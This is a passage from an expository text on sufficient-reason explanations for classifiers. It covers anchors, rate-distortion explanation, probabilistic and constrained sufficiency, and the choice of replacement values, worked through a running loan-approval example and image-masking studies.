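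The proof uses a classifier that answers yes if a given logical formula is true or if every switch in a long row is on. Each variable in the formula has several copies and counts as true only if all of them are 1. Every input in the instance is 1, so fixing a variable's copies makes the variable true, while leaving them random makes it almost certainly false.

If some assignment of values makes the formula true, fixing a fairly small set of copies produces that assignment with high probability. If no assignment makes it true, only the switches can produce a yes, and an explanation has to fix nearly all of them. An algorithm that found an explanation even close to the smallest size would therefore show which case holds and solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known fast solution.

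These are worst-case results, and Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people regularly solve NP-hard problems in practice. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites an earlier proof that finding a δ-sufficient set with no smaller one inside it is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. The same task is easy for trees when the guarantee is exact.

### Rate-distortion explanation

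Macdonald and colleagues responded to the hardness results with an approximate method for neural networks, which they called rate-distortion explanation, or RDE. The terms come from data compression, where storing less of a signal makes the reconstruction worse. Here the "rate" is the number of features kept, and the distortion is the average squared change in the classifier's score $s$ when the other features are random:

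$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(s(v) - s(y)\big)^2\Big].$$

The random input $y$ has the instance's values on $S$. If the score is 0 or 1, the distortion is half the probability that the class changes, so a set is δ-sufficient exactly when its distortion is at most $(1-\delta)/2$. With only A's income fixed, 3/8 of the combinations lead to refusal, so the distortion is 3/16.

To avoid searching through sets of pixels, the method turns the choice into a smooth problem.

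1. Each pixel gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 instead of being in or out. The altered pixel is $m_i v_i + (1 - m_i)\,n_i$, where $n_i$ is random, so 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it entirely.
2. The program looks for numbers that make $D(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$ small. The second term discourages keeping pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.
3. The distortion depends only on the mean and variance of the score, so the program estimates these without drawing samples. It treats the signals entering each layer of the network as if they followed a bell curve, calculates their mean and variance after that layer, and fits a new bell curve for the next one.
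4. The program follows the gradient to improve the numbers until it settles.

The third step is an approximation because real signals don't follow bell curves after passing through a layer. The simpler version of RDE also ignores correlations between signals, while another version tracks some of them. The fourth step may not find the best solution. RDE therefore ranks pixels without any guarantee. It also measures changes in only one class's score, which could stay steady while another class's score rises above it.

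In 2019, Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with seven methods, including SHAP and LIME, on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They used a version of the insertion test that starts from a random image, and measured how fast the distortion fell as pixels were inserted, averaging over 50 images per dataset. On the digits, it fell fastest with RDE. For a 6, RDE marked an area near the top that distinguishes the digit from a 0 or an 8. On the photographs, RDE had the lowest distortion when few pixels had been inserted, but other methods reached lower distortion later. The test favours RDE somewhat, because it measures almost exactly what RDE minimises.

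### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors are rules made of conditions that the instance meets, such as "credit score of 649 or less". Finding an anchor requires only running the classifier, so the method works for any kind of model. A condition can cover a range of values, so an anchor can apply to more inputs than a set of features fixed at exact values.

A rule's precision is the probability that a random altered input that meets the rule gets the instance's class. Its coverage is the probability that a random altered input meets the rule. Among rules with a precision of at least 0.95, the method looks for the one with the highest coverage. If we treat "income and employment" as a rule for A and draw applicants uniformly, the rule has a precision of 1 and a coverage of ¼.

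#### The search

The program builds rules by adding conditions to an empty rule. At each step, it has to find the most precise candidates in few runs of the classifier. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like that of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play runs the classifier on one altered input and wins if the class stays the same.

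The program keeps upper and lower bounds on each candidate's precision. It repeatedly tests the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound, and stops when the rival can't be ahead by more than a small margin. Clearly poor candidates get few tests.

Because one bad early choice could ruin a rule, the program keeps the ten best candidates at each step. It also discards any candidate with lower coverage than the best anchor so far, since adding conditions can only reduce coverage. Before accepting an anchor, it draws more inputs until its precision is above 0.95 with enough confidence, which the paper sets at 95%. An accepted rule may therefore fail on up to 5% of inputs, and there is a small chance that the true failure rate is higher.

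The public software differs somewhat from the published method. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the software's default version for text looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage, which can require a lot of computation. It also alters the text differently.

Tests by others suggest that anchors usually reach the promised precision. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), all the anchors exceeded the 0.95 threshold, while exact sufficient explanations almost always had a precision of 1. This is compatible with Marques-Silva's finding that many anchors fail the exact test, because that test allows no exceptions.

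#### The user study

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 people who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course and asked them to predict what a model would do on new inputs. Participants first saw some of the model's predictions without explanations, and later saw explanations from either LIME or anchors. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict only when very confident. The table shows the results after one explanation, listing LIME before anchors.

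| Task | Correct among answers given (%) | Questions answered (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3 / 100.0 | 89.2 / 43.1 | 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Recidivism | 98.1 / 97.8 | 55.4 / 24.6 | 24.6 / 14.4 |
| Questions about photo 1 | 57.5 / 93.0 | 71.5 / 31.9 | 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Questions about photo 2 | 76.3 / 98.9 | 54.2 / 27.3 | 11.1 / 3.7 |

Participants with anchors were faster and seldom wrong, but they answered less than half of the questions. On three of the tasks, anchors mainly seem to have helped people recognise when they didn't know. On recidivism, LIME did better after one explanation, since its users were equally accurate and answered more than twice as often. Anchors did better there after a second explanation, when accuracy fell to 72.9% with LIME but stayed at 95.8% with anchors. On income, LIME users were slightly more accurate after the second explanation,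 at 89.9% against 87.4%. With 26 participants, the individual figures are uncertain, but people using anchors were faster in every comparison.

#### Limits of anchors

Lowering the threshold doesn't always make an explanation short. In one case, a model predicted a high salary with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change would have altered the answer, and the anchor needed nine of the person's twelve features.

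Two anchors can also contradict each other, with one predicting a high salary and the other a low salary for the same person. Exact sufficient sets never contradict each other, because an input that matched both would have to belong to two classes. Ribeiro and colleagues expect conflicts to be rare and suggest raising the threshold if one occurs.

### Probabilistic sufficient explanations

Altered inputs can be unrealistic, so Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck introduced probabilistic sufficient explanations. These are minimal sets of features that keep the class the same with high probability under the distribution of the real data. That probability is hard to calculate. According to Amoukou and Brunel, Wang and colleagues first had to learn the distribution of the features, used averages in place of the probabilities, and could handle only yes/no features.

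Amoukou and Brunel estimate the probability with a random forest. When an instance reaches a question about a feature outside $S$, the tree sends it down both branches. The training examples that end up in the same positions as the instance serve as a sample of people who resemble it on $S$, and their classes give the estimate. Amoukou and Brunel prove that, under certain conditions, this estimate approaches the true probability as the data grow.

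A decision can still have many explanations of this kind, so Amoukou and Brunel also report the fraction of them that include each feature. If we require certainty, this fraction is 1 for B's income and guarantor, 0 for B's other two features, and ½ for each of A's four features.

Amoukou and Brunel also make the useful criticism that an anchor's precision is an average over everyone it covers. A rule for people aged 20 to 60 could have a precision of 96% even if half of the 20-year-olds got a different class. Each of their own rules must meet the threshold separately for every combination of values within its ranges, so a large, stable group can't compensate for a small, unstable one.

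### Scores for sufficiency and necessity

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, add a second number. For a condition $c$ and a class $y$, they define

$$PS(c, y) = \Pr\big(f(z) = y \mid c \text{ holds}\big), \qquad PN(c, y) = \Pr\big(c \text{ holds} \mid f(z) = y\big).$$

The first is the probability of sufficiency, which includes the precision of an anchor as a special case. The second is the probability of necessity, the share of inputs in class $y$ that meet the condition.

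For the lender's refusals, "no guarantor" has a sufficiency of 3/4 and a necessity of 2/3. "No income and no guarantor" has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of only 4/9, because five of the nine refusals are for other reasons. B learns from the sufficiency how reliable the explanation is, and from the necessity how many other refusals it covers.

"Necessity" has an unusual meaning here, the share of approved applicants who have a given feature. Five of the seven approved applicants have an income, so income has a necessity of 5/7 for approval. This fraction doesn't show whether A would lose the loan without an income, and A would still be approved.

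Their algorithm, LENS, goes through the conditions in the user's order of preference, such as shortest first. It keeps each condition whose sufficiency reaches the threshold, unless a preferred condition it has already kept makes the new one redundant. It then reports the share of the class that the list covers. At a threshold of 1, the list for approval could be the lender's two routes, which together cover every approval, whereas an anchor for A would give only one of them.

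### One set of features for every input

The requirement that one set of features be sufficient for every input can be relaxed in the same way. For the loan rule, only the full set of four features meets the strict requirement. Bassan and colleagues call $S$ a global $\delta$-sufficient reason if the probability of keeping the class, averaged over random inputs, is at least $\delta$. This average is the chance that two random inputs that match on $S$ get the same class.

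Averaging over applicants makes the probability monotone again. Fixing employment as well as the guarantor lowered the probability from 0.75 to 0.5 for B alone, but it raises the average over all sixteen applicants from 0.58 to 0.66. To see why, suppose the lender approves a share $p$ of the applicants in some group. Two random members get the same decision with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Fixing another feature splits the group, and the average of this probability over the parts is never lower than its value for the whole group.

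Removing features one at a time therefore works again. Bassan and colleagues prove that this method finds a minimal global set in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If the random inputs come from a fixed dataset, it does so for any model that runs in polynomial time. Finding a minimal set for one instance remains NP-hard for decision trees with independent features, and for neural networks and tree ensembles with a fixed dataset.

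A global set can still be long. Any three of the lender's features reach only 0.81, so a threshold of 0.9 requires all four. A global set also doesn't explain a particular decision, because the average can be high even when the set is a poor guide for some instances. Yang (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, notes that work on these sets has been purely theoretical and sets out a plan to test them on real classification tasks.

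### When the other 5% matters most

A 95% guarantee is useful for predicting what a model will do with ordinary inputs, as the participants in the user study did, but much less useful for finding out whether the model ignores a feature.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income and a job, except members of a minority that makes up 4% of applicants. If membership is unrelated to the other features, "income and a job" preserves an approval with probability 0.96. This explanation meets a 95% threshold without mentioning the minority, although the lender refuses all of its members. An exact sufficient reason would have to include the applicant's group. Darwiche and Hirth's theorems about bias rely on exact reasons, so an auditor can't apply them to explanations that hold only with high probability.

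The probability also doesn't describe the risk to any one person. The remaining 4% are members of the minority, who are certain to be refused, while everyone else with an income and a job is certain to be approved.

A small percentage of exceptions can still be a large number. With thirty free yes/no features, 5% of the combinations is about 54 million. Someone trying to get a harmful file past a malware detector can choose which change to make, so it doesn't matter to them that a random change would work only one time in twenty.

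Failures this common are at least easy to find. If 5% of inputs change the class, 59 random inputs have a 95% chance of including one that does. A program that estimates an anchor's precision will often have found some exceptions already, and it could show them next to the rule. In the minority example, an auditor would learn more from seeing a few refused applicants from the same group than from the figure of 96%. But if only one input in a million changes the class, a 95% chance of finding one requires about three million random inputs.

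## Which replacement values count

Keeping only A's guarantor fixed preserves the approval if we set A's other features to 0, but not if those features can take any values. So the instruction to alter the other features "arbitrarily" needs a replacement rule that specifies which values they may take or which distribution they come from.

### Five rules applied to A

People who test explanations mostly use one of five rules:

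- A baseline gives each free feature one fixed value, such as zero, grey or a mask token.
- The exact test allows every value in each feature's domain, in every combination.
- A distance limit allows only inputs close to the instance.
- Independent draws choose a random value for each free feature separately.
- Realistic draws choose values that could occur together with the fixed features.

To make realistic draws, we need to know which applicants can exist. We assume that anyone with a job also has an income, which rules out four of the sixteen combinations. In the table, we treat the other twelve as equally likely. The table's distance limit allows at most one feature to change, and its fractions are probabilities of approval.

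| Replacement rule | Keep guarantor | Keep employment | Keep income and employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | approved | refused | approved |
| every value | can be refused | can be refused | always approved |
| at most one change | always approved | always approved | always approved |
| independent draws | 5/8 | 5/8 | 1 |
| realistic draws | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The guarantor passes with zeros only because A's default record is already 0. With a baseline of ones, even an explanation with no features passes, because an applicant with every feature at 1 has an income and a job.

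If we keep A's job and set the other features to 0, we get applicant B, whom the lender refuses. If we instead draw realistic values for the other features, the job guarantees approval, because everyone with a job is assumed to have an income. But that assumption also rules out B, who has a job and no income.

A set that passes with every allowed value also passes under the other four rules if their replacement values belong to the features' domains. A mask token may not belong, because it isn't an ordinary word. The other four rules can disagree with each other in either direction. For example, the guarantor passes with zeros but isn't certain to pass with realistic draws, and employment is the reverse.

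The disagreement is just as large on trained networks. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) tested the same explanations under three rules on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The table shows how often the class stayed the same for anchors and for sufficient input subsets, a method described below.

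| Replacement for the free pixels | Anchors (%) | Sufficient input subsets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| small changes chosen by an attack | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| random values | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| black | 16.1 | 46.1 |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because the attack could move each pixel by only 0.12, and a tight limit makes the test easy to pass. With A and one permitted change, even the empty explanation passes. An attack can also miss inputs in another class.

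The tool often determines the rule for which replacement values count. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that programs that produce logical proofs usually assume every input is possible, while programs that sample inputs assume some distribution and can give only probabilistic guarantees. Someone who picks a tool for its speed may therefore adopt its replacement rule without noticing.

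### Leaving out impossible inputs

If some combinations of features can't occur, we can restrict the claim to those that can. Let $C$ be the set of possible inputs. A set $S$ is then sufficient under the constraint if

$$\forall x \in C:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(x) = f(v).$$

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier as a function defined only on possible inputs. In their example, doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together. The reason "the patient got drug A and not drug B" can therefore be shortened to "the patient got drug A", which covers the same patients.

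An ordinary algorithm can find the constrained reasons if we first count every impossible input as having the instance's class. An impossible input then can't refute an explanation. For A, this adds the people with a job and no income to the approvals, and the lender's rule simplifies to

$$\text{employment} \vee (\text{guarantor} \wedge \neg\,\text{default}).$$

A's sufficient reasons are now {employment} and {guarantor, default}. Counting the impossible applicants as refused would be a mistake. A's reasons would then be {income, employment} and {income, guarantor, default}, and the second would be longer than before only because it would have to exclude impossible applicants.

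Gorji and Rubin prove that every sufficient reason computed without the constraint contains one computed with it, so the constraint never makes an explanation longer. It can make one much shorter. If a classifier requires all of its $n$ features to be true, and the first can't be true unless the others are, the reason shrinks from $n$ features to one.

The theory assumes that the excluded inputs never appear in any data. That is a safe assumption about pregnant men in most datasets, but a much less safe one about people with a job and no income, such as unpaid interns and employees on unpaid leave. If a lender tells one applicant that a job guarantees approval, then rejects another who has a job but no income, the second applicant is a counterexample.

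#### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Constraints can also allow a feature that the classifier does not use to explain its output. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) demonstrates this with two binary features. The classifier outputs yes whenever the first feature is 0 and does not use the second. Under the constraint, the first feature can be 1 only if the second is also 1. When both are 0, the second feature alone is enough to explain the yes, because it guarantees that the first is 0. If the features meant "pregnant" and "female", being male would be enough to explain a man's result from a classifier that checks only for pregnancy.

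There can be many of these explanations. Suppose a classifier reads only the last of 21 features, and that feature is always 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are 1. When all 21 are 1, any ten of the first twenty form a sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 sufficient reasons that don't include the feature the classifier reads.

Cooper and Amgoud's solution uses coverage, the set of possible inputs that an explanation applies to. They discard a sufficient set if another one covers all the same inputs and more. In their small example, "the first feature is 0" covers two possible inputs and "the second feature is 0" covers only one of them, so they discard the second explanation. The same rule removes the 184,756 superfluous reasons. Checking coverage is computationally harder than checking sufficiency.

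However, coverage doesn't solve the problem for A. Among possible applicants, "employment" and "income and employment" cover the same four people. Cooper and Amgoud then prefer the shorter set, which omits income even though the lender's program reads it. If two features always have the same value and the classifier reads only one, explanations using either feature have equal coverage, so Cooper and Amgoud's method may return the feature that the classifier ignores.

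#### Using a dataset as the list of possible inputs

Another option is to count an input as possible only if it appears in a dataset. This takes much less computation, because checking an explanation requires only one pass through the data. Cooper and Amgoud show the risk with a rule of the same form as the lender's. In loan terms, two of their six records are people with an income, and both have a job, so income alone looks sufficient for A's approval. The dataset has no one with an income and no job, so the test treats such a person as impossible, even though the record may just be missing.

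Such explanations can contradict each other on new inputs. A classifier might label a mouse a mammal "because it milks its young" and an eagle a non-mammal "because it lays eggs". Both explanations hold in a dataset without a platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs.

### Allowing only small changes

A distance limit avoids wildly unrealistic inputs without a list of constraints. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, call a set $S$ sufficient within distance $\varepsilon$ if

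$$\forall x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \wedge \|x - v\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = f(v).$$

Adversarial examples are inputs within a small distance of the instance that get a different class. A set of features $S$ is sufficient within $\varepsilon$ exactly when every adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ changes at least one feature in $S$. A program that can decide whether adversarial examples exist can therefore also check whether an explanation is sufficient. In Hsieh and colleagues' measure, the smallest change to features outside $S$ that changes the class must be larger than $\varepsilon$.

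Huang and Marques-Silva give a classifier with three numerical features that outputs 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. The instance is (1, 1, 1), and distance is the sum of the changes to the features. If replacement values must stay within a distance of 1, the first feature is a sufficient reason by itself. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, the other two would have to add up to more than 4 to change the output, and their sum can reach only 3. Without a distance limit, a sufficient reason must include all three features.

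The explanation changes when the distance exceeds 2. At exactly 2, $x_2 + x_3$ can reach 4 and the class still holds. Just beyond 2, raising either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone is enough to break the second condition, so the explanation grows from one feature to three. A reader who sees only "feature 1" cannot tell how close this change is.

Raising the limit can only reduce the number of sufficient sets. If the limit is on how many features may change and it equals the total number of features, it excludes nothing, and the explanations are ordinary sufficient reasons, as Izza and Marques-Silva note. For A, the explanations are already ordinary sufficient reasons when two features may change, because all of A's contrastive sets have two features.

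A small limit on how much features can change suits a camera image with a little noise. It doesn't help test whether a classifier would still recognise a dog on a different background, because replacing a background is a large change.

### Presence and absence

Baselines usually represent absence, and one kind of explanation refers to absence explicitly. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrow two terms from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, and a pertinent negative is a factor whose absence is necessary for it. In their medical example, the absence of sputum and chills helps determine the diagnosis.

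Suppose an applicant has only a guarantor and a clean record in their favor. If 0 means "absent", the guarantor is a pertinent positive, because it secures approval when every other feature is 0. Default is a pertinent negative, because adding one would lead to refusal. The sufficient reason is {guarantor, default}, but testing against a zero baseline doesn't reveal that default matters, because it keeps that feature at 0.

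This doesn't work for A. The guarantor is still a pertinent positive, but a default isn't a pertinent negative, because A would qualify through income and job. A reader who is told only about the guarantor may not realise that approval through the guarantor also depends on a clean record.

*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative amounts to finding a counterfactual explanation. Only pertinent positives need a rule for replacement values, because one input in another class is enough to establish a pertinent negative. The paper also adapts methods for plausible counterfactuals to make pertinent positives more realistic.

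### Images with 95% of the pixels masked

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) started the best-known dispute about replacement values. It describes a search for sufficient input subsets, which are small parts of an input that keep the class the same when a mask covers the rest. The mask replaces each feature it covers with that feature's average value in the data. Carter, Mueller and colleagues avoided zeros because zeros changed the predictions more in their tests. Random values from the data had about the same effect as the average but took more computation.

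The search works backwards from the whole input:

1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the class's score the least. Repeat with the remaining features until none are left.
2. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Mask this subset and search the remaining features in the same way. Stop when the remaining features can't reach the threshold.

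The first step continues after the score drops below the threshold because the score can recover when fewer features are left. Starting with all the features also helps find those that work together, which adding one feature at a time to a blank input could miss. Unlike in Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a feature that the model ignores never ends up in a subset. But each subset has passed the test for only one replacement. With a mask of zeros, the method would return {guarantor} and {income, employment} for A.

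#### The overinterpretation study

The same researchers then applied the method to image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they kept the last 5% of pixels left in the backward search and masked the rest. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, ResNet20.

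| Training images | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| whole | whole | 92.5 |
| whole | selected 5% | 92.5 |
| whole | random 5% | 10.0 |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 92.5 |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.3 |

Networks trained on whole photographs were, on average, slightly more confident when given only the selected pixels than when given the full photographs. Four people classified 100 of the masked images and got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for people who see whole images and 10% for guessing.

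For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the researchers used a faster search that uses the gradient to mask many pixels at a time. A network called Inception v3 reached 90% confidence with only 9% of an image on average. These pixels clustered along the image borders, although the object that determines the class is usually near the centre. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo.

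Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. They think the networks rely on statistical quirks of the datasets and could fail on photographs from elsewhere. Alternatively, the networks' behaviour on an image that is 95% blank may reveal little about how they classify a photograph, because they were not trained on such images.

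#### Evidence that the patterns are real

As a control, the same amount of masking applied at random reduced accuracy to chance, so the mask alone doesn't produce the correct classes. The networks also needed fewer pixels for photographs they misclassified than for those they classified correctly, even though they were less confident about their mistakes. This links the small patterns to errors on whole photographs.

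Carter and colleagues' main evidence that the patterns belong to the data is that new networks learned to classify from the selected pixels alone, even when a different type of network had selected them. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original network.

However, this control doesn't rule out that the positions of the selected pixels carry information about the first network's prediction. The search chose those pixels, in the test images as well as the training images, by how well they supported that prediction. A new network could learn to decode this information and would then match the first network's accuracy, which is roughly what happened. The random pixels can't carry such information, because choosing them didn't involve a network. Networks trained on the random pixels still reached 50%, so scattered pixels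 do contain evidence about the class, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining 42 points comes from the photographs and how much from the selection.

#### Evidence that masking is the problem

Pixel subsets selected for one network rarely worked for other networks that hadn't trained on them. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another, which differed only in its random starting values, reached 25.8% on the same pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own. We would also expect this result if a network's response to a mostly blank image depended heavily on its starting values.

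Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much accuracy a network can lose just because the images are unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. The accuracy of a network trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so they still contained most of the useful information, but the first network couldn't use it.

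Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a more careful version of the argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They concede that, for one trained model, a drop in the score after masking is unambiguous, because replacing the features changed the output. They object that people expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and a model learns nothing about inputs that never appear there. Its output on those inputs depends on its starting values and training settings.

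One example is a language model trained to judge single words as positive or negative. To explain a judgement, someone replaces the word with a mask token and compares the scores. The mask token never appeared in the training data for this task, so every explanation compares the word's score with a score that the data didn't determine.

#### What the masked images establish

Given Hase and colleagues' concession, part of the overinterpretation result still holds. The network classifies these masked images with high confidence, which should matter to anyone who deploys it where cameras fail or images arrive damaged. The claim that it relies on the same pixels in an intact photograph needs further evidence.

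That step also leaves out the possibility that an image's classification, like A's approval, has several sufficient reasons. The bamboo at the border may be sufficient but not necessary, because the network might also recognise the panda from its face.

The location of the pixels also depends partly on the search. On CIFAR-10, the faster search found subsets concentrated at the edges, while the original search found different ones, and one cluster along the bottom border came from the way the program broke ties. Carter and colleagues reply that every subset from either search passed the threshold. That supports the claim that the subsets are sufficient under this mask, but it doesn't show that the border pixels are the ones the network relies on.

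### Training the model on altered inputs

Training a network on masked inputs keeps them from being unfamiliar to it. Hooker and colleagues used this idea in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They replace the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image, then train a new network from scratch. If its accuracy drops sharply, the replaced pixels were informative. By this measure, several popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

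One check of the test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put those four last. When features were removed in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve uninformative features had been removed.

But the retrained network isn't the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point, describing ROAR as more of a guide to the key features of a dataset. If the lender trained a new program without access to income, the program might infer income from employment and approve the same people. That wouldn't show that the old program ignored income. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is, which can distort comparisons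 between methods.

Hase and colleagues instead train the model they intend to explain with an extra copy of each training text, which has the same label but most of its words masked. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to masked inputs. Some ways of removing words produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but this mattered less than the training. Only someone who can train the model can use this solution, because an auditor who retrains a lender's existing model is no longer auditing the model the lender uses.

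Random masking during training may hide words or pixels that the model needs, so in 2025 Bassan and colleagues trained networks to select a sufficient set of features along with each prediction. Training also feeds the network a second input, which keeps the selected features and replaces the others, and penalises the network if the class changes or if the set is large.

The size of the sets depended heavily on the replacement rule. For digits, networks trained with random replacements kept 0.65% of the pixels, and those trained against small attacks kept 1.42%. With black replacements, the networks needed 23.69%, about 36 times as much as with random ones. Bassan and colleagues suspect that a constant replacement pushes the inputs further from ordinary images. For film reviews, random replacements led to larger sets, averaging 50% of the text, compared with 29% for mask tokens. Random words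 can add sentiment to a review, while mask tokens can't. So neither rule is stricter for every kind of data.

The training reduced accuracy here too. Accuracy fell by 4.7% on ImageNet, though it changed little on digits. The sets also failed the test on some inputs, so they don't guarantee that the classification stays the same.

### Filling the gap with realistic content

For images, a generative model can replace the missing part with plausible content. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) sampled replacements that fit the rest of the picture, then searched for the regions whose replacement changed the classifier's decision most. They reported more compact and relevant maps, with fewer artefacts, than those from methods that blur the image or add noise. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative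 models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added a similar model to three existing attribution methods. All three then produced more plausible images and became less sensitive to their settings.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) uses a newer kind of generator to change one chosen region and leave the rest of the image untouched. The generator starts from noise, and the classifier's gradients are unreliable on noisy, half-finished images, so the method estimates the finished image at each step and takes the gradient from that estimate. Inputs unfamiliar to the classifier can therefore disrupt the search even when the final image is realistic.

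With a good generator, features that the classifier doesn't use can again pass the test. Suppose we keep only the bamboo from a photograph of a panda. A generator trained on many photographs of bamboo may fill the gap with a panda, and the classifier will then label the image "panda". The bamboo passes the test even if the classifier uses only the generated animal. Employment passed the test for A in the same way, because realistic draws restored the income.

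Conversely, if we remove only the panda's face, the generator may fill in another one. The class then stays the same, and the face wrongly looks irrelevant. A blank mask would have avoided both mistakes, but the resulting image would have been unlike anything in the training data.

### Should impossible inputs count?

The argument for realistic replacements is that only possible inputs matter. If no applicant can have a job without an income, the way the program classifies that combination will never harm an applicant. Gorji and Rubin formalize this by requiring two classifiers that agree on every possible input to have the same reasons for their decisions.

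We can test this on a second lender whose program approves anyone with a job, or with a guarantor and a clean record. If a job always brings an income, the two lenders make the same decision on every possible applicant. The exact test gives different reasons for A's approval, {income, employment} at the first lender and {employment} at the second, while the constrained test gives {employment} at both. For predicting the first lender's decisions, the constrained test's shorter reason works just as well.

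The weak point is knowing which inputs are possible. An assumption about jobs and incomes can fail, as B shows, and a dataset can lack a combination because nobody with it has applied yet. Mistyped records and deliberate attacks also produce inputs that no honest applicant could. Chagas and colleagues found that boosted trees are often much less confident on other inputs covered by an exact explanation. Odd combinations may be part of the reason, but low confidence alone doesn't prove that an input can't occur.

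The argument for unrestricted replacements starts from the premise that the explanation is about the model. The lender's program gives an answer for every combination of values, even a job with no income, and those answers are facts about the program. An auditor who wants to know whether a program reads a protected feature can't accept an explanation that names another feature instead. Suppose a lender's program reads only gender, and in the lender's data all the men belong to one membership scheme and all the women to another. If replacement values had to be realistic, the lender could explain every decision by the scheme.

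This premise is sound for the auditor's purpose, and Hase and colleagues' objection doesn't refute it. They accept that the model's output on a masked input is a fact about the model, but they dispute whether it shows anything the model learned. A formula like the lender's applies the same rule to odd inputs as to ordinary ones, whereas a neural network's behaviour on odd inputs may be an accident of training. An ordinary user of such a network learns very little from a single nonsensical input that refutes an explanation.

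No replacement rule can satisfy both sides completely. If two features always have equal values, a classifier that outputs the first and another that outputs the second agree on every possible input, so Gorji and Rubin's requirement gives them the same reasons. But if reasons may include only features that the classifier reads, the only set the two classifiers could share is the empty one, which isn't sufficient because each classifier's output varies across possible inputs. Anyone who wants reasons to depend only on possible inputs has to accept some credit for unread features when features are linked in this way.

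### When changing one feature changes another

All five rules choose values for the free features and hold the named ones still. In life, a change to a free feature can cause a named one to change. Suppose that a loan default becomes public and costs A the job, and that A's income goes with it. The explanation "income and employment" leaves the default free, and it is a correct sufficient reason. But if A concludes that a default would do no harm, the reasoning fails:

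1. The default closes the route through the guarantor.
2. It also causes the loss of the job and then the income, which closes the other route.
3. The lender now sees someone with a guarantor, a default, no job and no income, and refuses.

No single feature change could have altered A's class, but one event did by changing three features. Causal links between features can also make the class easier to change. Someone with no income, no job, no guarantor and no default needs two feature changes to qualify through income and employment, but taking a paid job changes both.

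Realistic draws don't solve this problem. If we fix A's income and job and draw the default record from real applicants, we get people who defaulted and kept their jobs, and the lender approves them. The draws reflect which features real applicants have, but not what would happen to A after a default.

Logical constraints don't record the direction of causes either. Cooper and Amgoud use the example that if it rains, the road is wet. Under this constraint, a dry road guarantees that it isn't raining, so the dry road could explain a "no rain" answer even from a classifier that reads only the rain. But drying the road with a heater wouldn't stop the rain, so we can use the explanation to infer the weather from a dry road, but not to predict what drying the road would do.

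To answer A's practical question, we would have to specify what A does, work out how that changes every other feature, including the named ones, and run the classifier on the result. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the combined effect of a new income and a career change, which would do part of this. The calculation needs a causal model of A's life, which the lender's program can't provide, and a mistake in that model can make the advice wrong even when the explanation of the classifier is exact.

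## Finding sufficient sets and proving them

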